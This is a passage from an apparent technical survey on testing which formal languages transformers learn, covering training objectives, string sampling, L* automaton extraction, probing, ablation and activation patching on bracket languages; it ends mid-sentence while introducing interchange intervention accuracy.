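|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Hard attention to earlier positions | hard | hard | hard | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 |
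| AC⁰ | Fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | hard | hard | hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits with gates that compare a sum with a threshold | easy | easy | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | Counting | easy | hard | easy | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 |
| MPC (massively parallel computation) | Machines exchanging messages in a few rounds | easy | easy | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
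| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) | A small amount of information passing from one part of the string to the rest | hard | easy | hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | Average effect of flipping a bit | easy | hard | – | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| *Result at training length* | | easy | hard | hard | | |
| *Result on longer strings* | | easy | hard | easy | | |

These scores look less impressive next to a simple baseline. Most tasks were hard, so always predicting "hard" would have been right on 11 of 19 tasks at the training length and 10 of 16 on longer strings. Of the six theories that cover all the tasks, only C-RASP beat this baseline on longer strings.

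The theories tend to fail where they leave out something that transformers do. The star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO theories assume hard attention, which cannot average over a whole string, so they wrongly predict that majority is hard. C-RASP has only uniform averaging and cannot look up a position by its content, so it wrongly predicts failure on one-hop induction, where the network must find the previous occurrence of the last symbol and output the symbol that followed it. Transformers learned this task, and 5 of the 27 configurations generalised to the longest strings. TC⁰ and MPC allow more computation than training can use, and they predict success on many tasks that the networks did not learn.

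A theory can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP predict that parity is hard because their models cannot express it. But when the networks were trained on 65,536 examples of 8-bit strings, they got only 49.7% to 59.1% of those examples right, even though there are only 256 different 8-bit strings. Hahn and Rofin got transformers to fit parity on much longer strings, so an inability to express parity cannot explain the failure at this length. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is optimisation, which is closest to the sensitivity account.

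The bracket results are the hardest to explain. The network had to list every legal next symbol at every position of a valid string. When nesting depth was limited to 4, it solved the task at every size tested, up to 256 pairs of brackets, with either one or two kinds of bracket. With no limit on depth, it succeeded only up to 64 pairs. This fits the idea that a small, fixed set of states is easier to learn than an open-ended count.

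On longer strings, the order reversed for one kind of bracket. Networks trained with limited depth did not generalise to the longest strings, but one network trained with unlimited depth did. That network was one of five seeds in a configuration without position encoding. Training can therefore find a general solution, but it did so in only one of 135 runs. C-RASP has programs for both of these tasks and for the limited-depth task with two kinds of bracket. Its predictions for longer strings were wrong only on the two limited-depth tasks and one-hop induction.

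### Which languages to choose

Some languages are so easy to learn that they don't help distinguish between the theories. All the theories that apply predict success on "contains a 1", on "all 1s", on functions of a few fixed positions and, at the training length, on brackets of limited depth, and transformers do learn these. A language like "contains s" is still useful for trying out an analysis tool or following training in detail. Other problems are too hard. The networks failed, even at the smallest size, to decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph, so there was no successful algorithm to find.

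It is more informative to choose a language on which two specific hypotheses disagree:

- Majority separates averaging from hard attention.
- The language in which the last symbol other than e is a b separates them the other way round, because a head that finds the latest such symbol solves it and counting does not.
- One-hop induction tests whether the network looks up positions by their content.
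- Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 without a depth limit separate a counter from a stack. C-RASP has a program only for Dyck-1.
- The language (aa)\* shows what position vectors contribute. C-RASP can recognise it by checking whether the last position is even, but not without position information, so a researcher can train the same network with and without position vectors.

Parity is a good test of learnability, but several theories predict that transformers will fail on it, so a failure is weak evidence for any one of them. The researcher should at least check whether the network fits its training data. If it doesn't, the problem is optimisation or capacity. If it does but fails on longer strings, it may have learned a shortcut worth analysing.

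For each language, the researcher should write down the shortest correct program they can find and the shortest wrong program that would fit the planned training data. If the two programs agree on every string in the data, it is best to add some strings on which they disagree before training. Otherwise, a high score on similar test strings cannot show which program the network learned. The prediction should also include the number of layers, the type of position encoding and the length of the longest training string. In the bracket experiments, changing the position encoding or random seed was enough to turn success into failure.

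## Training the model and testing its behaviour

The difficulty of a language can depend on what the network has to output. For (ab)\*, the language of strings that repeat ab, a network only has to look at the current symbol to list the legal next symbols of a valid string. After a, only b is legal, and after b, the string can continue with a or end. To accept or reject arbitrary strings, the network has to check the whole string, because a single error anywhere makes the string invalid.

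Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers to list the legal next symbols in strings of this language, and the models scored 100% on strings of up to 100 symbols. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to accept or reject strings of the same language, written with 0 and 1. The best of 40 models got 86% right on strings of up to 500 symbols. The experiments also differed in string length and training settings, so the difference in objective may explain only part of the gap.

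### Three training objectives

A network that accepts or rejects strings turns the vector at the last position into a probability p that the string is valid. Its loss is −log p for valid strings and −log(1 − p) for invalid ones. This objective fits the formal theory best, because the theory defines classes of languages by machines that accept or reject strings. Butoi and colleagues point out that many experiments train networks on other objectives and then draw conclusions about such machines.

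When Delétang and colleagues trained networks to turn one string into another, transformers struggled to tell whether a string begins and ends with the same bit, while recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a state vector, did well. When Butoi and colleagues instead trained networks to accept or reject strings by the same rule, transformers had the best average score. But with this objective, each string provides only one bit of information, and the researcher has to make invalid strings.

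Bhattamishra and colleagues' benchmark of 27 languages made it common to test transformers on predicting which symbols can legally come next, a task earlier researchers had used for recurrent networks. After a prefix x, a symbol σ is legal if some continuation s makes xσs a valid string. A further label records whether the string may end at x. For most languages, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained on 10,000 valid strings of 1 to 50 symbols and tested on 2,000 strings from each range of lengths.

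A prediction counts as correct only if every label at every position is right. A string of 50 bits has 3 × 51 = 153 labels, so random guessing scores almost zero, whereas it scores 50% when the task is to accept or reject the string. Scores from the two tasks are therefore not comparable. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers and Butoi and colleagues' both failed on parity, although the former scored 0% on strings of 51 to 100 bits and the latter averaged 56% on strings of up to 500.

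The extra labels are sometimes very informative. If the rule is "the second bit is 1 and the fourth is 0", one valid string reveals it, because the labels show which bits are illegal at each position. The labels help less for parity. Any bit string can be extended to a valid one, so both symbols are always legal and only the label for ending the string depends on the state.

Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, proved that these labels do not make finite automata easy to learn in general, under standard cryptographic assumptions. They take a hard-to-learn yes-or-no rule on N bits, add one more bit, and call a string valid if the rule holds or the last bit is 1. Before the last bit, the only label that differs between strings is the one that gives the original rule's answer. This worst-case result also covers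 neural networks, but it doesn't imply that a small automaton like the one for parity is hard to learn.

The third objective is ordinary language modelling, in which the network assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. This objective needs no invalid strings, and researchers use it to train large language models. If the strings come from an automaton with known probabilities, the researcher can compare the network's probabilities with the true ones. But the network gives every symbol a probability above zero, so the researcher has to choose a probability threshold for rejecting strings.

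A model can also have a good loss when it has completely failed to track the automaton's state. Suppose a parity automaton ends the string with probability 0.1 in the even state, never ends it in the odd state, and otherwise produces 0 and 1 equally often. A model that ignores the state and always predicts the average probability of ending has a loss only about 4% above the minimum. The researcher should therefore measure the predicted probability of ending separately in each state.

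Butoi and colleagues also tried adding a loss for predicting the legal next symbols, a language-modelling loss, or both to the accept-or-reject loss. No combination helped consistently, and the accept-or-reject loss alone was best more often than any other option.

### Making valid and invalid strings

To produce valid strings, Butoi and colleagues choose a length, with every possible length equally likely, and then draw a string of that length. To do this, they calculate the probability of stopping after exactly r more symbols, for every state and every r. Walking through the automaton at random until it stops would produce mostly short strings.

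Suppose a random walk for parity has two states. In the even state it produces 0, produces 1 or stops, each with probability 1/3, and in the odd state it produces 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. The probability of stopping after exactly one more symbol is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 from the even state and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 from the odd state. For a string of length two, the sampler therefore chooses 0 or 1 as the first symbol in the ratio 1/9 to 1/6, or 40% to 60%. The second symbol must match the first, so the string is 00 or 11.

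Random strings are often too easy to reject as invalid examples. In a random string of 40 bits, about half of the neighbouring pairs contain two equal bits, while a string in (01)\* has no such pairs. A network could separate the two groups by estimating how often symbols repeat, without checking every pair. Butoi and colleagues therefore make half of their invalid candidates by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in valid strings. They usually make only a few edits, and discard any result that is still valid.

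These near misses were hard even for networks trained on many of them. Butoi and colleagues found that the transformer's loss was highest on strings about one or two edits away from being valid, both for (01)\* and for two kinds of bracket nested at most three deep.

Near misses made by a single edit cannot expose a network that only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, because one edit to a valid Dyck-1 string always makes those numbers unequal. Random strings are more useful here, because about 12% of those with 40 brackets have equal totals but the wrong order. The researcher can also target this shortcut directly by swapping an opening bracket with a closing one.

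### Position encodings, test lengths and seeds

A position encoding can supply part of the algorithm. Without position vectors or a start marker, a transformer cannot recognise (aa)\*, because attention averages identical vectors and gives the same output after three a's as after four. The same argument applies to parity on strings of only 1s. (A start marker changes this, because its share of the average shrinks as the string grows.)

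Bhattamishra and colleagues tested several position encodings on (aa)\*. They removed the residual connections, which carry each position's vector past the attention step, so that the network could not copy the position vectors to the output. An encoding that alternates between −1 and 1 gave 100% accuracy both within and beyond the training lengths, but 0% on (aaaa)\*, which needs a period of four. Learned position vectors gave 100% on both languages at the training lengths and 0% on longer strings. For (aa)\*, these vectors alternated in almost the same way, but training had produced none for later positions.

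The researcher also has to decide which lengths to use for choosing the learning rate, the stopping point and the final model. Butoi and colleagues trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and compared two validation sets, one with strings of up to 40 symbols and one with strings of up to 80. The short set shows how a network extends its rule when nothing rewards it for handling longer strings. The long set favours models that already handle longer strings. These are some of the transformer's scores on test strings of up to 500 symbols:

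| Language | Short validation set, mean of 10 runs | Long validation set, best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| First bit is 1 | 98% | 100% |
| Majority | 97% | 100% |
| (01)\* | 72% | 86% |
| Two kinds of bracket, depth at most 3 | 70% | 82% |
| Parity | 56% | 60% |

One column reports a mean and the other a maximum, so the difference between them does not isolate the effect of the validation set. Butoi and colleagues call the second column a test of expressivity, but a low score there does not rule out the existence of suitable weights, as Chiang and Cholak's hand-built parity transformer shows.

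Results on longer strings can also depend heavily on the random seed. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), five runs on the same addition data, with only the initial weights changed, differed considerably in accuracy on longer inputs. This accuracy also rose and fell during training, so the results depended on when training stopped. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that on a counting task, the seeds fell into two clusters, one that generalised to longer inputs and one that failed to. An average of 60% may then be far from the result of any single network, so the researcher should report every run.

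### Controlling what the training data contain

A network may do badly on part of a language because that part is hard or because the training data contained little of it. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to separate these explanations in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*. One of their automata has two branches. The first produces strings of a's, and the second, a version of parity, produces strings of a's and b's that start with b and have an odd number of b's. Changing the probability of the parity branch changes the number of parity strings, but also other things, such as the typical string length.

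Researchers usually sample many automata, train a network on data from each, and plot the network's error against how often a state or symbol occurred. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues instead control that count directly. For a given automaton, their sampler draws a set of strings that passes through chosen transitions exactly N times in total. Another version fixes the number of strings that use the transitions at least once.

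They measured the error separately for each state, transition or symbol, because an average over the whole language can hide a failure in one part of it. For a state q, the error is

D(q) = Σₓ w(x) · KL( p(· | q) ‖ p_θ(· | x) )

where x runs over all prefixes that lead to q, w(x) is the share of visits to q that come from x, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the network's next-symbol probabilities p_θ are from the true ones p.

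In the parity example, as the amount of parity data increased, the transformers' error in the odd state levelled off, while the recurrent networks' error fell to about a tenth of that level. So a shortage of examples does not fully explain the transformers' difficulty. This comparison used the best of ten runs for each architecture, so it does not show how a typical run behaves.

A second experiment used random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols. When Snæbjarnarson and colleagues set the number of occurrences of a symbol, more occurrences meant less error. When they only observed the number, the error rose until around 250 occurrences and then fell. The error rose at first because the automata that naturally produced few occurrences were easier to learn, not because more examples make a symbol harder to learn. The two methods also gave different results at most states of a fixed 40-state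 automaton in which only the probabilities varied.

These results are a good reason to control the data, but they do not show how many examples a transformer needs. Each architecture had one fixed size, and the networks trained on the automaton's full next-symbol probabilities, which carry more information than ordinary strings. The intervention also fixes only the count, so more visits to a state can still come with longer strings.

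### Extracting an automaton with L*

Test scores show how often a network is wrong, but not which language it has learned instead. If that language is regular, the researcher can try to recover its automaton with L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton by putting two kinds of query to a "teacher", which here is the trained network. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) defines a membership query as asking whether a given string is in the language, and an equivalence query as asking whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton misclassifies.

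The algorithm treats two prefixes as the same state until it finds a continuation after which the answers differ. It keeps the answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. For a network trained on parity, it goes like this:

1. The only column at first is the empty continuation, which asks about the prefix itself. L\* asks about the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts the empty string and 0, and rejects 1.
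2. The row for 1 differs from the row for the empty string, so 1 must lead to a new state. L\* adds it and asks about 10 and 11. The network rejects 10 and accepts 11.
3. Both rows match existing states. The table is now closed, which means that adding a symbol to any state's prefix leads to a state already in the table.
4. L\* reads off the automaton. There is an accepting state for the empty string and a rejecting state for 1. A 0 stays in the same state and a 1 switches to the other. This is the two-state parity machine, after five membership queries.

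Now suppose the network has learned a wrong rule and rejects only strings with exactly one 1. It gives the same five answers, so L\* proposes the same machine. An equivalence query might return 111 as a counterexample, because the network accepts it and the machine rejects it. L\* then adds 11 and 111 to the table.

The empty string and 11 are both accepted, so they look like the same state. But after another 1, the network rejects the string 1 and accepts 111. Two prefixes with equal rows must still have equal rows after the same symbol, and a table that breaks this rule is called inconsistent. L\* repairs it by adding the continuation 1 as a column:

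| Prefix | Accepted? | Accepted after another 1? |
|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | no |
| 1 | no | yes |
| 11 | yes | yes |
| 111 | yes | yes |

There are now three different rows, so the new machine has three states: no 1s, one 1, and two or more. The network's rule, as this machine describes it, differs from parity because it treats all strings with two or more 1s alike.

Running a network on a string answers a membership query, but nobody can answer an equivalence query by running it on infinitely many strings. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed an approximation for recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). They divide the network's state vectors into regions and treat each region as a state of a second automaton. They compare this automaton with the proposed one, starting with the shortest strings. When the two conflict,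 either the proposed automaton is wrong, which gives a counterexample, or a region is too coarse and they split it. For some networks that had seemed perfect, this method quickly found misclassified strings.

### Automata from trained transformers

Zhang, Wei and Sun extended this method to transformers in *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024). They trained a recurrent model to imitate the transformer and then extracted an automaton from that model. A researcher should compare such an automaton with both the transformer and the target language, because it can describe the transformer well even if the transformer has not learned the language.

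*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) argues that the recurrent model is unnecessary and ties the automaton's states to an imitation of the transformer instead of the transformer itself. The paper uses the transformer's own vectors just before the output layer. It also extends L\* to Moore machines, automata that give each state an output label, so the method also works for networks that predict legal next symbols.

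They trained one-layer transformers to predict the automaton's state on strings of 32 symbols, with three runs for each of seven languages. The method recovered the correct machine in all three runs for five languages, and in two of three runs for the language of strings that start with 1, where one network had learned badly.

On parity, the method returned the correct two-state machine in two of three runs, although the networks made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. Near the end of 100-symbol strings, the extracted machines agreed with the networks only about half the time. The method probably missed this mismatch because its search for counterexamples starts with short strings, which the networks got right. A researcher should therefore compare an extracted machine with the network on long strings before treating it as a description of what the network has learned.

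Extraction revealed more about networks trained only on valid strings. For the language of strings with only 1s, the training data for such a network contains no 0s. The extracted machine had a single state that accepts everything, and it agreed with the network on all the test predictions. The network had not learned that a 0 makes the string permanently invalid.

Adriaensen and Maene also show that a common score can miss this kind of error. Some researchers count a string as rejected as soon as the network marks one of its symbols as illegal, and ignore everything after that. On brackets of limited depth, a network that correctly marks an illegal bracket but then processes the rest of the string as if that bracket had not occurred would get a perfect score, although it has learned a different language.

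*An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues, 2024) extends the algorithm to automata that assign weights such as probabilities to strings, which suits networks trained as language models. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) proves that valid strings with labels for legal next symbols are enough to identify any automaton with at most n states. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that efficient algorithms for such data could recover which strings a language model can produce. Both results still require a regular language. No finite automaton exactly describes a network that has really learned Dyck-1, for example.

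An automaton can match the network on every string without showing how the network's layers compute the answer. For parity, L\* would return the same two-state machine for Chiang and Cholak's transformer, which averages the bits and compares fractions, and for a recurrent network that switches between two states at each 1. Adriaensen and Maene's method links the machine's states to regions of the transformer's final vectors, but this shows only how the network groups strings at the end of its computation. The researcher has to examine the earlier layers' activations to find out how they produce those groups.

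## Finding what the network stores and whether it uses it

If a transformer tracks nesting depth, the depth should be somewhere in its activations. But finding it there does not show that the network uses it, because activations can contain information that no later step reads. In two 2026 studies, researchers removed depth from the activations of small transformers trained on brackets. In one study the networks kept choosing the right closing brackets, and in the other they got almost every string wrong. Both results can be correct, because the two tasks require different information when the network produces its output.

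### Linear probes and control probes

A linear probe predicts a number such as depth by computing w·h + b, where h is the network's vector at one position. The researcher fits w and b on some strings and tests them on others, without changing the network. To predict a category, the probe computes a score for each category and picks the one with the highest score.

A probe can score well because the network has computed the variable, or because the probe has learned to work it out from something simpler in h. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe on these labels, which it could only memorise. The difference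 between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. Adding a hidden layer barely changed accuracy on the real labels (97.3%) but raised it to 92.8% on the random ones, which reduced selectivity to 4.5 points.

In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) probed one-layer transformers trained on Dyck-1 and on interleaved brackets, where each kind of bracket must balance separately but different kinds may cross, as in ([)]. Linear probes recovered the depth of each kind of bracket with high accuracy, while probes trained on random labels did little better than guessing. The researchers also recovered depth from a network they had compiled with Tracr from a known bracket-checking program. They did not claim that the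 trained networks use the depth.

Random labels do not rule out every simple clue a probe could use. In Dyck-1 each symbol changes the depth by exactly one, so the depth is even only after an even number of symbols. A probe that reads only the position can therefore exclude half of the possible depths. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related objection that pure memorisation best solves Hewitt and Liang's control, which may therefore look nothing like the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls for position. One gives all vectors at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among those vectors.

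A probe can also decode a variable from directions that have no effect on the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens when a researcher fits a probe by least squares. If z is the activation along one of the data's principal directions, f is the variable and n is the number of examples, the probe gives that direction the weight

weight = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)

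where λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get a huge weight from a tiny correlation. In a small transformer, the probe without a penalty had a decoding error about 40 times lower than the best penalised probe. But when Emneby and colleagues changed the activations along its directions, the output barely moved, and its error in steering the output was about 110 times higher. They chose the penalty by testing which probe steered the output best, which decoding accuracy alone could not have shown.

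### Ablation, attention knockout and activation patching

Ablation removes part of the activations. A researcher can set a component's output to zero or to its average over the data. To remove a direction w of length 1 that a probe has found, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

If the output gets worse, later steps needed something along w on these inputs. If the output stays the same, the network may not need the variable, the vector may hold a second copy of it, or other components may take over. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe "backup" attention heads that start doing a task only when a researcher disables the heads that normally do it.

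Attention knockout stops one position from getting information directly from another by setting the attention weight between them to zero. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used it to trace how facts reach the end of a sentence. Only attention moves information between positions, so a knockout can show that the network depends on a particular connection in a particular layer, but not what information that connection carries.

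Activation patching copies activations from a run on one string into a run on another. Suppose a network predicts `)` after `([]` and `}` after `{[]`. If copying one vector from the first run into the second makes the network predict `)`, that vector was enough to restore the first answer. Copying from the second run into the first tests whether the original vector was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two tests can give different results. If a later step needs two vectors, A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If either vector is enough, restoring A works and corrupting A does nothing.

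Patching can only trace what differs between the two strings. Here only the type of the outer bracket differs, so the experiment cannot find depth, which is the same in both. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that the result can depend on how researchers corrupt the input and measure success. Patching becomes an interchange intervention when a proposed algorithm predicts exactly how the output should change.

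All these methods can create activations that the network never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. If natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Such an activation may be harmless, or it may trigger a mechanism that normal inputs never trigger.

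In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such mechanisms in language models. Some interventions then gave the expected answer only because of the planted mechanism, and measuring how far the changed activations were from natural ones did not reliably identify these cases. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons being outside their natural range, compared with about 30% in one setting with an unmodified Qwen model.

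### Nested brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one head on a Dyck language with 20 kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. They also trained four harder variants with up to 40 kinds of bracket and depths up to 18. Their main measure was long-distance accuracy, or how often the network gets a closing bracket right when its opening bracket is at least ten positions earlier. The basic networks scored between 98.2% and 100%.

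Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, had already built a two-layer transformer for such languages by hand. Its first layer computes the depth at every position. Its second layer finds the latest opening bracket at the current depth and copies its type. After `()[{}` the depth is 1. The opening brackets at depth 1 are `(` and `[`, and `[` is the later one, so the next closing bracket must be `]`.

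The attention in the trained networks looked similar. In the first layer it was spread widely, and in the second about 98% of it went to the opening bracket that still needed closing. (*How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) had reported that second-layer attention in trained networks matched brackets.) When Sharma and colleagues blocked the connection to this opening bracket in the four harder variants, long-distance accuracy fell by 96.7 percentage points on average. Blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points. The remaining accuracy was about 5% with 20 kinds of bracket, 3% with 30 and between 2% and 3% with 40, roughly what a network would score by guessing the type.

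Blocking a random connection is a weak control, because such a connection usually carries almost no attention. Blocking one that carries 98% of the attention makes all the other weights about 50 times larger, since the weights must add up to 1, and this could disrupt the network by itself. For its controls, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), another knockout study, blocks other meaningful kinds of connection in the same layers.

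Patching supports the same account without this distortion. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket, then restored the original activations at the position where the network predicts the matching closing bracket. Restoring them before the second layer's attention had no effect, while restoring them after it recovered the right answer every time. That recovery was guaranteed, because everything the network computes after that point depends only on the restored vector. The failure before the second layer's attention is the informative result, because it shows that the bracket type had not yet reached that position.

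### What removing depth showed

A probe could decode depth from the same networks. Its predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67 in the basic network, and it explained between 71% and 89% of the variation in depth in the harder variants. Yet removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not lower long-distance accuracy in the harder variants. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network encodes depth but does not need it there to make its predictions.

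They also probed for distance, which is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms. Removing the distance directions did less harm than removing the same number of random directions from the 64-dimensional vector:

| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, distance directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
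| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

The output clearly depends little on the first few distance directions, but it is less clear that these directions contain the network's information about distance. On ordinary test strings, the probe's predictions had larger squared errors than always guessing the average distance. The probe may also have relied on directions along which the activations barely vary, as in Emneby and colleagues' experiments. Removing such directions would change the vector less than removing random ones. Measuring the variance along the probe's directions would test whether the probe relied on them.

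Another result suggests that removing a probe's direction can fail to show that the network uses a variable. A probe always identified the type of bracket that must close next, but removing its direction did much less harm than blocking attention. Sharma and colleagues infer that the network uses this information in the attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But the output layer reads only the residual stream, so the bracket type has to be there when the network predicts the closing bracket. A single direction is unlikely to hold 20 types, so removing it probably left most of the information in place, and the same could have happened with depth.

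Depth and distance seem to help direct the attention. When Sharma and colleagues removed probe directions from the query and key vectors in the second layer, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 directions and by 0.89 with 32. This fits the hand-built network, which needs depth to find the matching bracket but not after it has copied the type. The evidence that the attention depends on depth and distance in particular is only suggestive, because Sharma and colleagues report no comparison with random directions for this test, and in the residual stream removing random directions had done more damage than removing the probe's.

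Sharma and colleagues trained the same architecture on a simple form of English subject–verb agreement. Each sentence had one subject followed by up to three phrases with other nouns, as in "the keys near the cabinet", and the network had to choose a singular or plural verb. Four networks reached 99.2% to 99.4% accuracy. In three of them, blocking the second layer's connection from the verb position to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also used the first layer, and failed when they blocked this connection in both layers. A probe recovered the subject's number at least 99% of the time. These experiments replicate the attention result, but they are weaker evidence that networks store variables they do not use, because Sharma and colleagues do not report removing a decodable variable from these networks.

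### Interleaved brackets

In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) tested whether transformers use the depth information that Tiwari and colleagues had found in them. He trained one-layer, four-head transformers on interleaved brackets until they got every validation string right. He then trained a linear probe for the depth of each kind of bracket and found the direction along which the probe's scores vary most. As he removed more of this direction from the final hidden state, the share of strings the network got entirely right fell to nearly zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

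The network in this experiment had to list all the legal next symbols. With interleaved brackets, a closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth for its own kind is above zero, so the output layer needs information about the depth for each kind. One layer can supply this with the averaging method of Bhattamishra and colleagues, and in their trained networks the attention output correlated at about 0.99 with depth divided by length.

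In the nested-bracket task, as Altabaa and colleagues describe it, nesting depth determines whether another opening bracket is legal and whether the string may end, but the type of the latest unclosed opening bracket determines which closing bracket is legal. Long-distance accuracy measures only whether the network gets the closing bracket right.

| | Sharma and colleagues | Singh |
|---|---|---|
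| Language | Nested brackets, limited depth | Interleaved brackets |
| Network | 2 layers, 1 head | 1 layer, 4 heads |
| What the output layer needs for the score | Type of the matching bracket | Whether each depth is above zero |
| Measure | Closing brackets right over long distances | Whole strings right |
| Effect of removing depth | None in the harder variants | Almost no strings right |

What an ablation can show also depends on where it is made. Singh changed only the final hidden state and passed it straight to the output layer, so his result shows that the output layer uses the depth direction, but not whether any earlier step uses depth. It also cannot separate the exact depth from the simpler fact that the depth is above zero, which is all the output layer needs. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes after the final layer and seem to have removed depth there as well. If so,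 their ablation came after all the attention steps and could not test whether attention uses depth.

The measures also exaggerate the contrast, because a network that gets 90% of positions right gets a whole 50-symbol string right only about 0.5% of the time if its errors are independent. Singh found a smaller drop when he scored each position separately.

Researchers could test this explanation in Sharma and colleagues' networks. If it is right, removing depth after the final layer should damage predictions about whether the string may end, even if the network still chooses the right closing brackets. Removing depth completely before the second layer's attention should damage the choice of closing bracket as well.

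### From "decodable" to "used"

A researcher who has decoded a variable can work through these steps before claiming that the network uses it:

1. Write down where the proposed algorithm needs the variable and which outputs depend on it. In the hand-built network for nested brackets, the second layer's attention needs depth, and the choice of closing bracket then needs only the type.
2. Probe at that place, with a penalty on large weights. Compare the result with controls for position, the current symbol and the most common value.
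3. Test the probe on longer and deeper strings, and report its errors as well as its correlation. On deeper strings, Sharma and colleagues' depth probe still had a correlation of 0.38, but its squared errors were twice those of always guessing the average.
4. Change the variable at the place where the algorithm needs it, and let the rest of the network run. Changing the final hidden state tests only the output layer.
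5. Train a new probe on separate data and use it to check that the change worked. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call a change complete if it fully alters the target variable, and selective if it leaves other variables alone (a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's). In the language model BERT, they found that replacing one value with another was more reliable than removing the variable. For brackets, this could mean changing the depth from 1 to 0 and checking whether the network now allows the string to end.
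6. Use fair controls, such as random directions with similar variance or other connections with similar attention weights.
7. Check that the network still gives sensible output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, interpreted a change in a language model's true-or-false answers only if it still answered "True" or "False".
8. Repeat the test on several training runs. One of Sharma and colleagues' bracket networks did the matching in its first layer, where a test of only the second layer could have missed it.
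9. Limit the claim to the place, the inputs and the outputs tested. "The output layer reads depth to decide which brackets may close" is a claim that Singh's experiment can support, whereas "the network computes with a stack" needs evidence about the earlier steps.

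## Testing a specified algorithm against the network

Saying that a network implements an algorithm is a larger claim than saying that its output layer uses nesting depth, because an algorithm has several variables and a rule for computing each one. The algorithm therefore predicts how the output should change when any variable changes. Causal abstraction can test these predictions. The researcher writes the algorithm as variables and equations and assigns each variable to a part of the network. They then use activation patching to swap that part's activations between two inputs, and compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.

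### A swap worked by hand

Take binary increment, which means adding 1 to a binary number. Write a 4-bit number as b₁b₂b₃b₄, with the highest place first. For each place k, the algorithm has three variables:

- the input bit, Bₖ = bₖ
- the carry, Cₖ, which is 1 if every bit to the right of place k is 1, and 0 otherwise
- the output bit, Yₖ = Bₖ XOR Cₖ, which is 1 if exactly one of Bₖ and Cₖ is 1

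The last place has no bits to its right, so its carry is always 1 and its bit always flips.

For 0111, the top input bit is 0 and the carry into it is 1, so the top output bit is 1 (the full answer is 1000). For 0101, the lower bits include a 0, so the carry into the top bit is 0. If the algorithm runs on 0111 with the carry from 0101, the top output bit becomes 0 XOR 0 = 0. So if some part of the network holds the carry, copying that part from the run on 0101 into the run on 0111 should change the network's top output bit from 1 to 0.

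This swap is an interchange intervention, with 0111 as the base input and 0101 as the source. No actual number has the lower bits 111 and a carry of 0, so the network cannot have memorised the answer for this combination.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often such predictions are right:

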